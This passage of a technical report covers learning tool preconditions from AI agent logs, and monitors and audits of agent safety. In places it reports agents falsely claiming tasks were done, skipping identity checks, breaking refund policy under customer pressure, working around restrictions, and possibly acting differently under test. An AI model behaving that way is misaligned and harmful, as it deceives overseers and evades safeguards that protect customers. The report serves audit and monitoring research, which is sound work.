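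More realistic tests can reduce a model's suspicion that it is being tested. AISI extended Petri, an Anthropic framework, to simulate a coding agent working inside an AI company, and models considered the possibility of a test much less often there than in Petri. AISI also ran the simulation on summaries of tasks from its staff's real use of a coding agent, which helps to separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the artificial setting. In a related evaluation, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage by four leading models working as coding assistants on safety research.

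An auditor can also compare the tests with the deployment log in situations that both cover. Suppose the refund agent verifies all 300 customers in tests but only 291 of 300 similar customers in deployment. If its true rate in tests were also 97%, the chance of a perfect score would be about one in 10,000, so the agent almost certainly behaves differently in tests. Its test results for rarer situations, which the deployment log doesn't cover, then deserve little trust. A close match would be reassuring, but only about the situations that were compared.

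## What has been learned from the logs of language-model agents

Planning papers usually start from a list of fluents and their values, like the table of four refund calls. A language-model agent's log instead contains messages, arguments and returned data, which someone has to turn into fluents before learning can begin. For the refund agent, W (the order is within the window) follows from the purchase date, but the only evidence for V (the customer is verified) might be a message in which the agent thanks the customer for confirming a date of birth.

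Even long, neatly formatted logs may not be enough to infer a tool's preconditions. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and concludes that detailed logs may still lack the necessary evidence, and that records with the same structure may differ in meaning. For example, "status: approved" could mean in one system that the bank accepted the payment and in another that a manager allowed the refund.

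### Choosing the vocabulary

The simplest approach is to use a fixed vocabulary. A person lists the fluents in advance, and a program or a language model fills in their values at each step. The learned preconditions are easy to read and compare, but they can only include facts that the person thought to list.

A language model can also propose the vocabulary. *ExoPredicator* (2025), a paper on robot planning, describes a system that prompts Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for candidate facts and then translates them into Python code that computes their values. Code gives the same answer every time, but the paper assumes that the recorded state contains every feature the facts depend on, and an agent's log may not contain them all.

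If a language model fills in the values by reading the log, it should describe the state before each call without access to the call's result. Otherwise it may infer from a refused refund that the order was late. W would then seem to predict refusals perfectly, but only because the model had used the refusals to work out W.

Learned embeddings remove the need to choose fluents. An embedding turns text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A program can use these numbers to compare runs, but a person cannot read a condition such as "the order is within the window" from them.

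### When a fluent is missing

Suppose the vocabulary for the refund agent includes F (the order is loaded), V and M (a manager has approved the refund), but not W. After the two successful calls, the elimination rule gives {F, V} as the strictest hypothesis. This model isn't sound, because it allows refunds for late orders, which the tool refuses. A longer log won't help, because no list of the available fluents can express the missing condition. The learned preconditions of every other tool that depends on the window, such as one for exchanges, will have the same error.

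If W isn't in the vocabulary, the learner allows the call without any warning. This is more dangerous than a masked fluent, which only makes a sound learner more cautious.

*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to detect missing facts. Its system learns when a robot's skills work, starting with no vocabulary. It looks for a successful and a failed attempt at the same skill that its current model predicts should both succeed, then prompts a language model for a fact that distinguishes them. It does the same if a success and a failure appear to change the same facts.

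The refund log contains such a pair. Without W, calls 1 and 3 start from identical states, with the order loaded, the customer verified and no manager's approval, but call 1 succeeded and call 3 failed. A language model given both orders might well suggest their age as the difference.

It might also suggest something irrelevant, since any two orders differ in many ways. A random fact that is true of half of all orders has a 50% chance of separating one success from one failure, but only about a one in 500,000 chance of separating ten successes from ten failures. SkillWrapper therefore scores each proposed fact on all the attempts so far and keeps it only if the score is high enough.

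The test needs failures, so it can't find anything in a log that contains only successes. SkillWrapper gets failures by choosing what the robot tries, for example by aiming for sequences in which, by its estimate, about half of the attempts will succeed. It also assumes that skills are deterministic. With agent tools, a server outage could produce the same kind of pair, and the language model might then invent a condition to explain it.

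### Preconditions from demonstrations

Logeswaran, Sohn and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to combine language models with the elimination rule in *Code Models are Zero-shot Precondition Reasoners*. They rewrote each demonstration as a short program in which every action was a function. They then asked a code-writing model to complete an "assert" statement at the start of each function, which gives a condition that must hold for the program to continue. Finally, they applied the elimination rule by running all the demonstrations and discarding any assertion that failed in even one of them.

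They tested the method on dialogues about services such as restaurants and buses, with ten demonstrations for each of ten subjects, and on a text-based household game called ALFWorld, with 12 demonstrations. The F1-scores, which combine precision and recall, were:

| Method | Dialogues | Household game |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the demonstrations | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Code model asked directly | 0.75 | 0.68 |
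| Code model with elimination | 0.84 | 0.90 |

The errors are of the kind illustrated by the refund agent's identity check. In the restaurant dialogues, the system may tell the user a detail, such as an address, if the user has asked for it. In every demonstration, a database search had also succeeded first, so the method listed a successful search as a second precondition, and recall for this action fell to 0.57.

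The method can also miss real preconditions. A bus search requires a destination, a departure point and a date, but the learned list left out the destination. Either the code model never proposed it, or it was removed by a later step that drops assertions that seem redundant in the demonstrations, even though they may matter elsewhere. The method therefore lacks the soundness guarantee of ordinary elimination, and its precision on the dialogues was 0.92.

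The learned conditions were still useful. When Logeswaran and colleagues used them to filter the actions of an agent in the household game, the share of its actions that met the real preconditions rose from 81% to 96%. Its success rate rose only from 44% to 48%, so most of its failures must have had causes other than unmet preconditions.

These are preconditions of single actions, not of the agent's sub-goals. Logeswaran and colleagues also designed the state variables by hand, which they name as a limitation. The variables include the objects the agent can see and the details the user has given.

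### Contract2Tool

*Contract2Tool* (Suresh Babu and Iyer, 2026) applies the planners' idea to agent tools by giving each tool a contract. The contract lists the facts the tool requires, the facts it produces, a risk label and optionally a cost. A language model writes the contract from the available evidence, and a program translates its terms into a fixed vocabulary and rejects any that don't fit.

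A filter uses the contracts to determine which tool the agent needs next and hides the others. It can hide a tool the agent needs if the tool's contract has too many preconditions, or show a tool too early if the contract has too few.

The test used 100 invented tools, many of them for calendars, email and documents, including decoys that resemble the right tool. Each had a correct contract written by hand. Suresh Babu and Iyer gave the language models six kinds of evidence: the tool's name, the name with a description, those with a schema, all of these with short documentation, execution traces, and documentation with traces. Averaged over several models, the text alone gave these results:

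| Evidence | Preconditions (F1) | Effects (F1) | Entire contract correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.77 | 0.86 | 43% |
| Name and description | 0.72 | 0.86 | 44% |
| Schema added | 0.99 | 0.80 | 54% |
| Documentation added | 1.00 | 0.77 | 51% |

The schema made the biggest difference to the preconditions, probably because many of them concern information the agent must already have. For example, a tool that updates a calendar event needs the event's identifier, which the schema lists as an argument. The refund agent's F resembles such a condition, since the agent has to get the order's details from somewhere. But W would not appear in a schema, because the agent doesn't pass the order's age to the tool.

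More text made the inferred effects slightly worse. Several models inferred from the description of a calendar search that it produces a list of events, but in the benchmark's contract it produces the identifier of a specific event, which the agent needs for its next call. Traces make this clear because they record the state before and after each call, and the identifier appears in the state after the search.

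With both documentation and traces, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 for preconditions and 0.98 for effects, and 77% of its contracts were entirely correct. Suresh Babu and Iyer also checked whether the filter would show the right tool at each of the 283 steps in the correct solutions. With Opus's contracts from documentation alone, the filter showed the right tool at 84.1% of steps, no tool at 7.8%, and a wrong tool at the rest. When the contracts came from traces, with or without documentation, it showed the right tool at every step.

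Four language models then used the filter to carry out 102 tasks. They succeeded in 98.0% of them with Opus's contracts and 99.0% with the handwritten ones, compared with 77.5% when all 100 tools were visible. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku did worse with Opus's contracts than with the handwritten ones, succeeding in 92% of tasks rather than 96%. The filter also cut the average number of tokens per task from 26,172 to 2,528. Suresh Babu and Iyer left a fifth model, Llama 3.3 70B, out of these averages because it failed nearly every task even with the handwritten contracts.

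These are good results for choosing tools, but they show little about inferring preconditions from logs. The preconditions taken from the text were already correct, and the traces mainly added effects. Nearly all the traces were successful, so they couldn't have shown that any condition was necessary. The tools were also mock-ups, with no real outages, permission errors or irreversible consequences.

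All 283 steps in the check come from correct solutions, so the check also can't reveal an unnecessary precondition that holds in all of them. If every correct solution read an event before updating it, a contract that wrongly required this would still pass.

The text is also unlikely to work as well for real tools. The benchmark supplied documentation for its tools, but descriptions of real tools are sometimes missing or wrong. Suresh Babu and Iyer acknowledge that real traces may be noisy and biased toward common workflows, and recommend tests on larger collections that include failures. Contract2Tool mostly recovers what this report calls declared preconditions.

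### Rules from failed runs

In *RIMRULE*, Gao, Yao and colleagues (2026) run an agent on a set of training questions and collect its failures, which Contract2Tool's traces mostly lacked. A language model compares each failed run with a correct run for the same question and proposes an if-then rule that would have prevented the mistake. They keep the rule only if the agent does better on that question with the rule in its prompt.

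In one case, the agent had to find a medieval prince's maternal grandfather. It asked the tool for him directly and got the reply that there was no data. The resulting rule is that if a question involves a specific family relationship, the agent should first look up the people in between. In this case, it should look up the mother and then her father.

A second step removes or generalizes rules, weighing their total length against the number of failures they correct. A language model also creates a closed vocabulary for the rules, which helps the system find relevant rules for a new question.

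The main tests used Llama 3.2, a small model with three billion parameters, on two benchmarks of tool use:

| Method | ToolHop | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 26.5% | 50.1% |
| Similar examples in the prompt | 29.9% | 54.5% |
| RIMRULE | 31.1% | 56.6% |

The rules also raised accuracy on questions with tools that were absent from the training set, from 35.1% to 43.1% on ToolHop and from 45.0% to 48.5% on BFCL. Most larger models also did better with rules learned from Llama 3.2's mistakes, though GPT-4o's score on ToolHop fell from 58.1% to 57.4%.

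A rule of this kind is advice to the agent, not a precondition of the tool. But its "if" part describes a kind of task on which the agent failed without help, so "the question doesn't involve a family relationship" might belong in the effective precondition of the unaided agent. Testing this would require measuring how often the unaided agent succeeds on questions with and without such a relationship. Gao and colleagues instead measure how much the rules help.

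### State machines

Other researchers use traces to learn what the agent usually does next and represent this as a state machine, a diagram with circles for states and arrows for the steps between them.

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, reduce each message in a log to one symbol, such as the name of the tool that the agent called. They then merge all the points in all the runs that follow the same symbol. The machine's state is therefore just the last thing that happened, and an arrow from one symbol to another means that the second followed the first somewhere in the log. (They drop most arrows that occur only once.)

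State machines built from twelve public datasets, covering areas such as coding, web browsing and customer service, had between 7 and 43 states and took less than a second to build. They could reproduce at least 99.7% of the steps in new runs. On the eight datasets of real runs with known outcomes, the machines rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of shuffled ones. The method needs fairly little data. For a set of coding runs with 51 transitions between states, about 693 independent runs are enough to be 95% confident of seeing every transition, if each appears in at least 1% of runs.

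In tests on eight datasets, a language model predicted the agent's next step more accurately when its prompt included probabilities from one of these machines than when it included workflows extracted by an earlier method, Agent Workflow Memory. The improvement ranged from 0.8 to 25.3 percentage points.

But a machine for the refund agent would show only that issue_refund follows the identity check, not whether the tool requires the check. It would also have no state for the refund window. Cho and colleagues describe their machines as summaries of the observed sequences, not of the process that generated them.

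They also built one machine from the runs of four language models on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, and it could reproduce each model's runs perfectly. This is not very surprising, since the machine contains nearly every transition that any of the four produced. A more informative result is that the separate machines for the four models had 80% to 92% of their transitions in common. Pooling logs from different models may therefore do little to distinguish habits from requirements if the models share the same tools, tasks and prompts.

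*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to choose the symbols. The model reads all the runs and proposes categories for what the agent did and what it found out, then merges those with the same meaning and labels every step. The Alergia algorithm then learns a Markov chain, a state machine with a probability on each transition. Alergia merges points in the runs that are followed by similar sequences of steps, so a state can reflect more than the last step.

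The data came from an agent that tests computer security, with 20 runs on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable machines. To see whether the chains contained useful knowledge, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used them to guide two smaller models from the Ministral family. The smaller one succeeded in 3 of 60 runs without help and in 17 with a suggestion from the chain at each step. The larger one went from 1 success to 23. When the smaller model was instead given the most common successful path all at once, it succeeded in only 1 of 60 runs.

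A Markov chain can also give the probability of reaching a goal within h steps from a given state, which is central to the definition of an effective precondition. In one chain, the agent had a 0.4 probability of reaching its goal within two steps of a certain discovery. An auditor could calculate this probability for every state and keep the states where it exceeds a threshold θ.

However, the states in these chains describe what the agent has just done and seen, and each chain covers a single machine. The chains therefore show how well a run is going, but not which starting conditions lead to success. The estimates are also rough. If 8 of 20 runs succeed from some state, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%.

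### Predicting success and failure

A model that predicts success from the starting state would be closer to an effective precondition, but most predictors use data from all or part of the run. Researchers usually score them by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

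Cho and colleagues trained a classifier on features of their state machines, such as how often a run visits each state and how unusual its steps are. On complete runs, its AUROC reached 0.941 on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench. On coding tasks it was 0.799, compared with 0.720 for simple statistics such as run length.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) points out that a failure predictor's AUROC may reflect the difficulty of the tasks. In its example, an agent attempts two coding tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run of the easy task a risk of 0.1 and every run of the hard task a risk of 0.9 has an AUROC of 0.9, even though it uses no information from the runs themselves. Within each task, its AUROC is 0.5, because all the runs have the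 same score.

In three large collections of agent runs, over 99.93% of the pairs used to compute the AUROC compared runs of different tasks or different models. A predictor that used only each model's failure rate on each task reached an AUROC of 0.945. On pairs of runs of the same task by the same model, predictors that used only the early part of a run scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

This is a problem for stopping failing runs early, but not for finding effective preconditions. An effective precondition is supposed to separate starting states by how often the agent succeeds, and differences between tasks do this. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a predictor by Ge and others that uses only properties of the task and has an AUROC of 0.841 on new coding tasks, or 0.786 with only the text of the problem. So the starting state contains a lot of information about whether an agent will succeed.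 However, the predictor outputs a score, not a list of conditions that an auditor could check.

In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) study how runs of the same task differ. They ran three language models 50 times on each task from three benchmarks: τ²-bench, BFCLv3 (function calling) and AgentClinic (diagnosing patients). They turned every action and response into an embedding and trained a small neural network, Precog-RM, to place successful and failed runs of the same task far apart. Precog-RM classifies a run of a new task by comparing it with a few runs whose outcomes are known.

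With about 33 labeled runs of each new task for comparison, Precog-RM's AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.95. It matched or beat the best classifier trained separately for each task in eight of nine combinations of benchmark and model. With two successes and two failures per task, it did at least as well as those classifiers with eight of each. It also worked fairly well on language models that weren't used in its training, but on a new benchmark it did no better than an untrained network.

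These high scores are consistent with the near-chance scores of the early predictors because here Precog-RM reads the complete run and can compare it with labeled runs of the same task. Another variant can stop a run early, but only once its confidence reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9 on τ²-bench, it stopped 45% of the runs early and was right about 84% of those.

Precog-RM can't reveal an effective precondition, because it compares runs that all start from the same task, so whatever separates the successes from the failures must have happened later. Gill and colleagues also excluded every task on which the agent always succeeded or always failed in ten trial runs, since such a task gives no successes and failures to compare. But these tasks matter most for effective preconditions. A task with a true success rate of 95% has a 60% chance of being excluded, and one with a rate of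 99% has a 90% chance.

### An experiment to measure effective preconditions

None of these studies measures an effective precondition as defined here. Contract2Tool and the work of Logeswaran and colleagues produce readable conditions, but only for single calls and without success rates. The predictors estimate the chance of success but don't give conditions. SkillWrapper comes closest in its definitions. For each skill, it tries to learn the set of states from which the robot's own way of carrying out the skill succeeds, excluding states where the goal already holds. This is the effective precondition of an agent that always does the same thing in the same state, so θ doesn't matter.

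An experiment on the refund agent could use a test copy of the shop that enforces the real rules. The sub-goal would be "the payment system accepted the refund", with a fixed limit on the number of calls. The experimenters would choose perhaps six yes-or-no facts about the starting state, such as whether the order is within the window, whether the customer can pass an identity check and whether part of the payment was a gift card. This gives 64 starting states, so 50 runs from each would require 3,200 runs of the same version of the agent. This is feasible, since Gill and colleagues' results on held-out tasks alone are based on roughly 13,000 runs.

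**Success has to be judged from the payment records, not from what the agent tells the customer.** Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs on τ²-bench. In the parts of the benchmark where only the agent can change the data, the agent claimed to have completed the task in 45% to 48% of failed runs. Language models used as judges were poor at detecting these false claims, with an AUROC of at most 0.65 even when they had the full task specification. They relied on signs such as confident closing language.

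**The experimenters should hold out whole starting states, not just individual runs.** They could learn the conditions from 48 of the states and test them on the other 16. If the same states appeared in both parts, a table of each state's past success rate would predict the test results well without containing any general condition, like the predictor that used only each task's failure rate. They should count the states that the learned conditions wrongly accept separately from those they wrongly reject, since wrongly accepting a state may do far more harm.

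Fifty runs are enough only for clear cases. To be 95% confident that a state's success rate is at least 90%, the experimenters need at least 49 successes in 50 runs. A state with a true rate of 99% has a 91% chance of passing this test, but one with a true rate of 95% has only a 28% chance. States close to the threshold would need more runs.

Some states will probably have a middling success rate, such as 60%, either by chance or because the six facts leave out something important, such as whether the customer has two similar orders. To find out which, the experimenters could take ten orders from one such state and run each 50 times with the same opening message. If six orders nearly always succeed and four nearly always fail, an important fact is missing, and they could ask a language model what distinguishes the two groups, as SkillWrapper does.

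The log should keep refused calls and failed runs, with the state before and after each call. The experimenters could also add an undocumented condition to one of the tools, much as the missing-documentation tests described earlier hid information about working tools. A learner that relies on documentation, as Contract2Tool largely did for preconditions, would miss this condition, so a learner that found it must have used evidence from the log.

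## Whether a learned model can support a safety audit

An auditor who wants to know whether the refund agent is safe has at least three separate questions:

1. Can the agent reach a forbidden state, such as one in which an unverified customer has received a refund?
2. Does the system enforce a safeguard, such as the identity check, or does the agent only follow it out of habit?
3. Has the agent's behavior changed since the last audit?

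Answering the first question, whether the agent can reach a forbidden state, requires a complete model, which allows everything the real tools allow and perhaps more. If the state is unreachable in that model, the agent can't reach it with the real tools, whatever it decides to do.

For the second question, the auditor can compare the strictest hypothesis with the most permissive ones. If a condition is in every most permissive hypothesis, the tool must enforce it, because no list without it fits the log. If a condition is missing from the strictest hypothesis, the tool doesn't require it, because it has accepted a call without it. The four refund calls give these answers:

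| Condition | In the strictest hypothesis | In every most permissive hypothesis | Does the tool enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F: order loaded | yes | yes | yes |
| W: within window | yes | yes | yes |
| V: identity verified | yes | no | unknown |
| M: manager approved | no | no | no |

The third question is mostly about the agent, but these models describe its tools. To answer it, the auditor needs violation rates for similar starting states before and after a known date. Suppose the agent skipped the identity check in none of 3,000 refunds before an update and in three of 300 after it. If the rate hadn't changed, the chance of all three violations falling after the update would be less than 1 in 1,000.

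An auditor can still use the models to detect changes in the tools. If a tool refuses a call that the sound model allows, the tool has probably become stricter. If it accepts a call that the complete model rules out, either the tool has become less strict or the model was wrong. The second case is more urgent because a safeguard may have disappeared.

### The direction of error

The real system lies between the two models:

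transitions in the sound model ⊆ real transitions ⊆ transitions in the complete model.

Any state reachable in the sound model is reachable in reality, and any state unreachable in the complete model is unreachable in reality. If a state is reachable only in the complete model, the log is not enough to determine whether it is reachable in reality.

When a sound model is wrong, it understates what is possible. This suits an agent that plans with the model, because at worst the agent finds no plan and has to ask a human for help. But the same error gives false reassurance to an auditor who wants to know what could go wrong.

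The sound model learned from the refund log allows a refund only if F, V and W all hold, so it never allows one to an unverified customer. An auditor who relied on it would report that the tool blocks such refunds, when in fact the tool would send the money. The complete model also allows refunds to unverified customers, so an auditor using it would correctly conclude that the four logged calls don't rule them out.

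An auditor can use a sound model to prove that something bad is possible. Suppose the shop plans to require a manager's approval for every refund. The sound model allows refunds without approval because call 1 succeeded without it. The auditor can therefore warn the shop that the current tool won't enforce the new rule, and list the calls that would break it.

### What "this cannot happen" depends on

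Under the complete model, issue_refund should never refund a late order, because {F, W} is the only most permissive hypothesis left after the four calls. But this conclusion depends on a single refusal, call 3, and on four assumptions.

**The record is correct.** If call 3 failed only because of an outage, the log no longer shows that the tool checks the window.

**The vocabulary must contain the real reason for a refusal.** The tool may have refused call 3 because the customer's account was frozen. If no fluent records this, the learner will attribute the refusal to W, the only available candidate that was false.

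**The values are observations.** If somebody filled in "late" because the refund failed, the argument is circular.

**The conditions have the assumed form.** Suppose the tool really requires F and either W or M, so that a manager can approve a late refund. All four calls would have had the same results, so the learner would still conclude that late refunds are impossible, and no contradiction in the log would alert the auditor. A learner that also considered either-or conditions would not rule out manager-approved late refunds.

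The claim so far concerns only one tool, but to show that a late order can never lead to a refund, the auditor has to consider every tool the agent can call. Suppose the agent also has a tool called edit_order, which it has never used. In a sound model, this tool is never available. In the best complete model, as Aineto and Scala define it, the tool can run in any state and lead to any other state, because every list of preconditions and effects still fits the log. This one unused tool therefore makes every forbidden state reachable in the complete model, for instance because it might change the purchase date.

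Even a frequently used tool can cause this problem. If the agent has sent emails only about recent orders, the log is consistent with an email tool that turns late orders into recent ones. That is absurd, but the learner lacks the background knowledge to reject it. A single logged email about a late order that stays late would rule it out.

A complete model learned from an ordinary log will therefore often leave nearly everything reachable. The auditor can rule some of this out by adding outside knowledge to the model, such as "no tool can change a purchase date", and should list these additions in the report. The auditor can also read the code of the rarely used tools, test those tools, or ask the operator to remove them.

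Tools that run arbitrary code or database queries are the hardest case, because they may let an agent get around a restriction on another tool. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its models often worked around a restriction instead of stopping, so a precondition people had assumed did not actually limit what the models did.

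### Events that never appear in the log

If the tools permit a harmful event, the next question is how often the agent will cause it. A log with no such events doesn't show that the rate is zero.

Suppose the event has probability p in each trial. The chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

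| Trials without an event | 95% upper bound on the rate | Expected events in a million calls at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

So if 3,000 refund calls include no payment to an unverified customer, the agent could still make 1,000 such payments in a million calls.

The bound is often looser than the length of the log suggests. The 3,000 runs may come from only 50 benchmark tasks, each repeated 60 times. If the task largely determines whether the agent misbehaves, the auditor has closer to 50 independent trials, and as many as 6% of similar tasks could make the agent misbehave.

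Many runs also don't test the safeguard, because a conversation with a customer who easily passes the identity check is little evidence of what the agent does when a customer can't. If only 2% of the 3,000 customers can't pass, the log contains 60 relevant trials, and the agent might pay up to 5% of such customers.

Finally, the auditor has to be able to detect violations. If reviewers notice only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. The log also has to be complete, since an agent or employee who can delete records can hide any violation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on agent traces and related topics and found few reports of logs that would reveal tampering.

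### When the customers or the agent change

The 3/n bound, like the guarantees for learned models, applies only to future trials that resemble the past ones. In the example above, 2% of customers can't pass the identity check and the agent refunds at most 5% of those, so at most 0.1% of conversations end in a bad refund. If people learn that the agent sometimes refunds customers who can't pass, the share of such customers might rise to 20%. The upper bound would then be 1%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

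People who want to exploit the agent will also try harder than ordinary customers. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, tested agents in the online shop from τ-bench. Without added safeguards, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the shop's policy in 93% of the ordinary tasks. In 17 new tasks where the customer wanted something the policy forbids, the figure fell to 24%. OpenAI's GPT-5 went from 92% to 71%. In one case, a customer insisted on a refund through PayPal instead of to the original credit card, and Claude tried to issue it even though its prompt contained the rule against it.

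The models, tools and policy were the same, so an auditor who had seen only the ordinary tasks would have had no reason to expect such a large drop.

A new model may also lack the old one's habits. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, compared three models on customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. OpenAI's o4-mini changed customers' accounts without the required identity check seven times in 140 runs. They found no such case in 140 runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or 144 runs of GPT-4.1. (Even if those runs were independent, the rate for each of these two models could be as high as 2%.)

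An operator who switched from one of these models to o4-mini could lose a safeguard that had looked reliable. If the tools had enforced the check, it would have applied to either model.

### A monitor learned from traces

An operator can also use a learned model while the agent is running. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, present a monitor that tries to predict unsafe behavior early enough to prevent it. (They called an earlier version Pro2Guard.)

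An expert first describes the unsafe state with a few yes-or-no facts. For a household robot, these facts might be that the stove is on and that the robot has been out of the kitchen for too long. The system uses these facts to convert each logged run into a sequence of states, then counts how often each state follows another. In the paper's example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, so the estimated probability of that transition is about 17%.

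The system uses the resulting Markov chain to calculate the probability that a run will stay safe from its current state. If this probability falls below a chosen threshold, the monitor can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt.

The household version also allows for steps that are absent from the log, by adding one to the count of every step that the expert considers possible. If the log contains 30 visits to a state with three possible next states, a step that never occurred gets a probability of 1/33, or 3%. This is a reasonable guess but not an upper bound, which would be about 10%. If the expert has declared the step impossible, its probability is zero and the monitor will never warn about it. For the refund agent, it would be a mistake to declare payments to unverified customers impossible just because the policy forbids them.

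Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the monitor on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model, with 30 training runs for each scenario. The monitor gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios, but the stricter thresholds also caused many false alarms on safe runs:

| Minimum probability of staying safe | Time between warning and violation | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
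| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The longest warning came nearly 39 seconds before the violation, which is not very impressive because the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe case at that threshold. At the threshold that produced no false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation.

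They also tested it on a household agent that used GPT-4o mini:

| Response of the monitor | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Add a warning to the prompt | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

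The strictest setting prevented 94% of the unsafe runs but cut completed tasks by 82%. Warning the agent was a better compromise than stopping it.

The learned probabilities are too imprecise for an audit. The researchers calculate that the household model would need between 530 and 100,000 runs per task to be within ten percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence, and they used 30. Even with enough runs, a ten-point error would be far too large for a claim about an event that happens once in 1,000 runs. The researchers also point out that the guarantee doesn't cover a poor choice of facts. If the refund agent's monitor didn't track V, it would treat verified and unverified customers alike.

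### Checks with written or extracted rules

An operator who already knows the rules does not need to learn them from examples. Several systems check an agent's calls against explicit rules, either after the run or before each call.

AgentPex, a system by Sharma and colleagues, checks finished runs. A language model reads the agent's prompt and tool schemas and extracts explicit rules, such as "verify the customer before changing the account". Further calls to the model then judge whether each run followed the rules. This takes about nine calls and costs about two cents per run.

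AgentPex found at least one broken rule in 48 (83%) of the 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score on the benchmark. However, most of the violations it recorded for this model were fairly harmless. In 449 of 723 cases, the agent wrote to the customer in the same message as a tool call, which the policy forbids.

Sharma and colleagues manually checked 13 violations that AgentPex had flagged, and all were real. With so few checks, as many as 21% of such flags could still be false. They checked only two runs that AgentPex had classified as compliant, so there is little evidence about how many violations it misses. They also used one of its scores to detect failed tasks. The score had an AUROC of 0.68 and detected only 48% of the failures, partly because database errors often don't show up in the conversation.

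AgentPex tests compliance with policy preconditions, but its findings can also help infer tool preconditions. If the tools accepted o4-mini's changes to unverified customers' accounts, those calls show that the tools don't enforce the identity check, which the other two models' logs couldn't have revealed.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses rules written in temporal logic instead of a language model's judgment. Temporal logic can express conditions on the order of events, such as "every search must eventually lead to a citation". A run's score is the weighted share of its rules that the agent followed. The system can also check each call before it happens, but it can't enforce an "eventually" rule this way because the agent might still comply later.

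Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 kinds of workflow with simple arithmetic tools. One setting blocked a forbidden call and gave a warning, but let the call through if the agent repeated it. This raised compliance in five of the seven models, for example from 0.60 to 0.87 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A stricter setting ended the run after repeated violations, and it gave the lowest compliance of any setting for three models. (They write that it was four models, but their results show three.) They warn that stopping mid-transaction can itself do harm. A refund agent might, for instance, have canceled an order but not yet returned the money.

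In normal use, experts would write the rules. For the benchmark, a program derived them from one correct run of each task. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94% of the tasks correctly but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of its calls. Elkoussy and Perez suspect that models take shortcuts, but some of the rules may require an order that the task doesn't need, only because the program that produced the correct run used it.

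Agent-C, by Kamath and colleagues, blocks every call that would break a written rule. Before each call, a logic solver checks whether the run could still satisfy the rules after this call. If not, the language model has to generate something else. The rules can refer to the current data and to earlier calls. For example, the agent may open an order only after looking up the customer, and the order must belong to that customer.

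With Agent-C, overall compliance rose from 77% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 84% to 100% for GPT-5. Both models also completed slightly more tasks within the rules. In the 17 shop tasks with malicious customers, Claude's rate of harmful outcomes fell from 29% to zero.

Kamath and colleagues prove that Agent-C never allows a call that breaks the rules. The proof covers only the rules that someone has written, and it assumes that nothing else changes the tools' data. In a real shop, for example, another employee might change the payment details between the check and the refund.

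*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) starts even earlier, with the agent's plan. The agent first writes a plan with branches for different situations. An automated prover then checks that every path through the plan meets the tools' preconditions, obeys the policy and can't get stuck. If the plan fails, the agent gets up to eight more attempts. A monitor also checks each call during the run and blocks it if it would break a rule.

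Soteria's agents broke no rules in 207 tasks with any of four language models, while the other methods followed the rules in at most 93% of tasks on any benchmark. Soteria's agents also completed more tasks without violations. With Claude Opus 4.6, their success rate on the airline tasks was 88%, compared with 56% for the best alternative.

The verified plans alone didn't ensure that the agents followed the rules, since an agent can depart from its plan. Without the monitor, GPT-5.4 mini followed all the rules in 80% of the airline tasks and Gemini 3 Flash in 58%.

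A compliance rate of 100% can also mislead, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. Soteria's agents completed only 9% to 19% of 43 especially long tasks. The rules can be wrong too. A language model drafted them and people checked them, but He and colleagues still had to correct some and add others while reviewing the results.

### What a learned model could add

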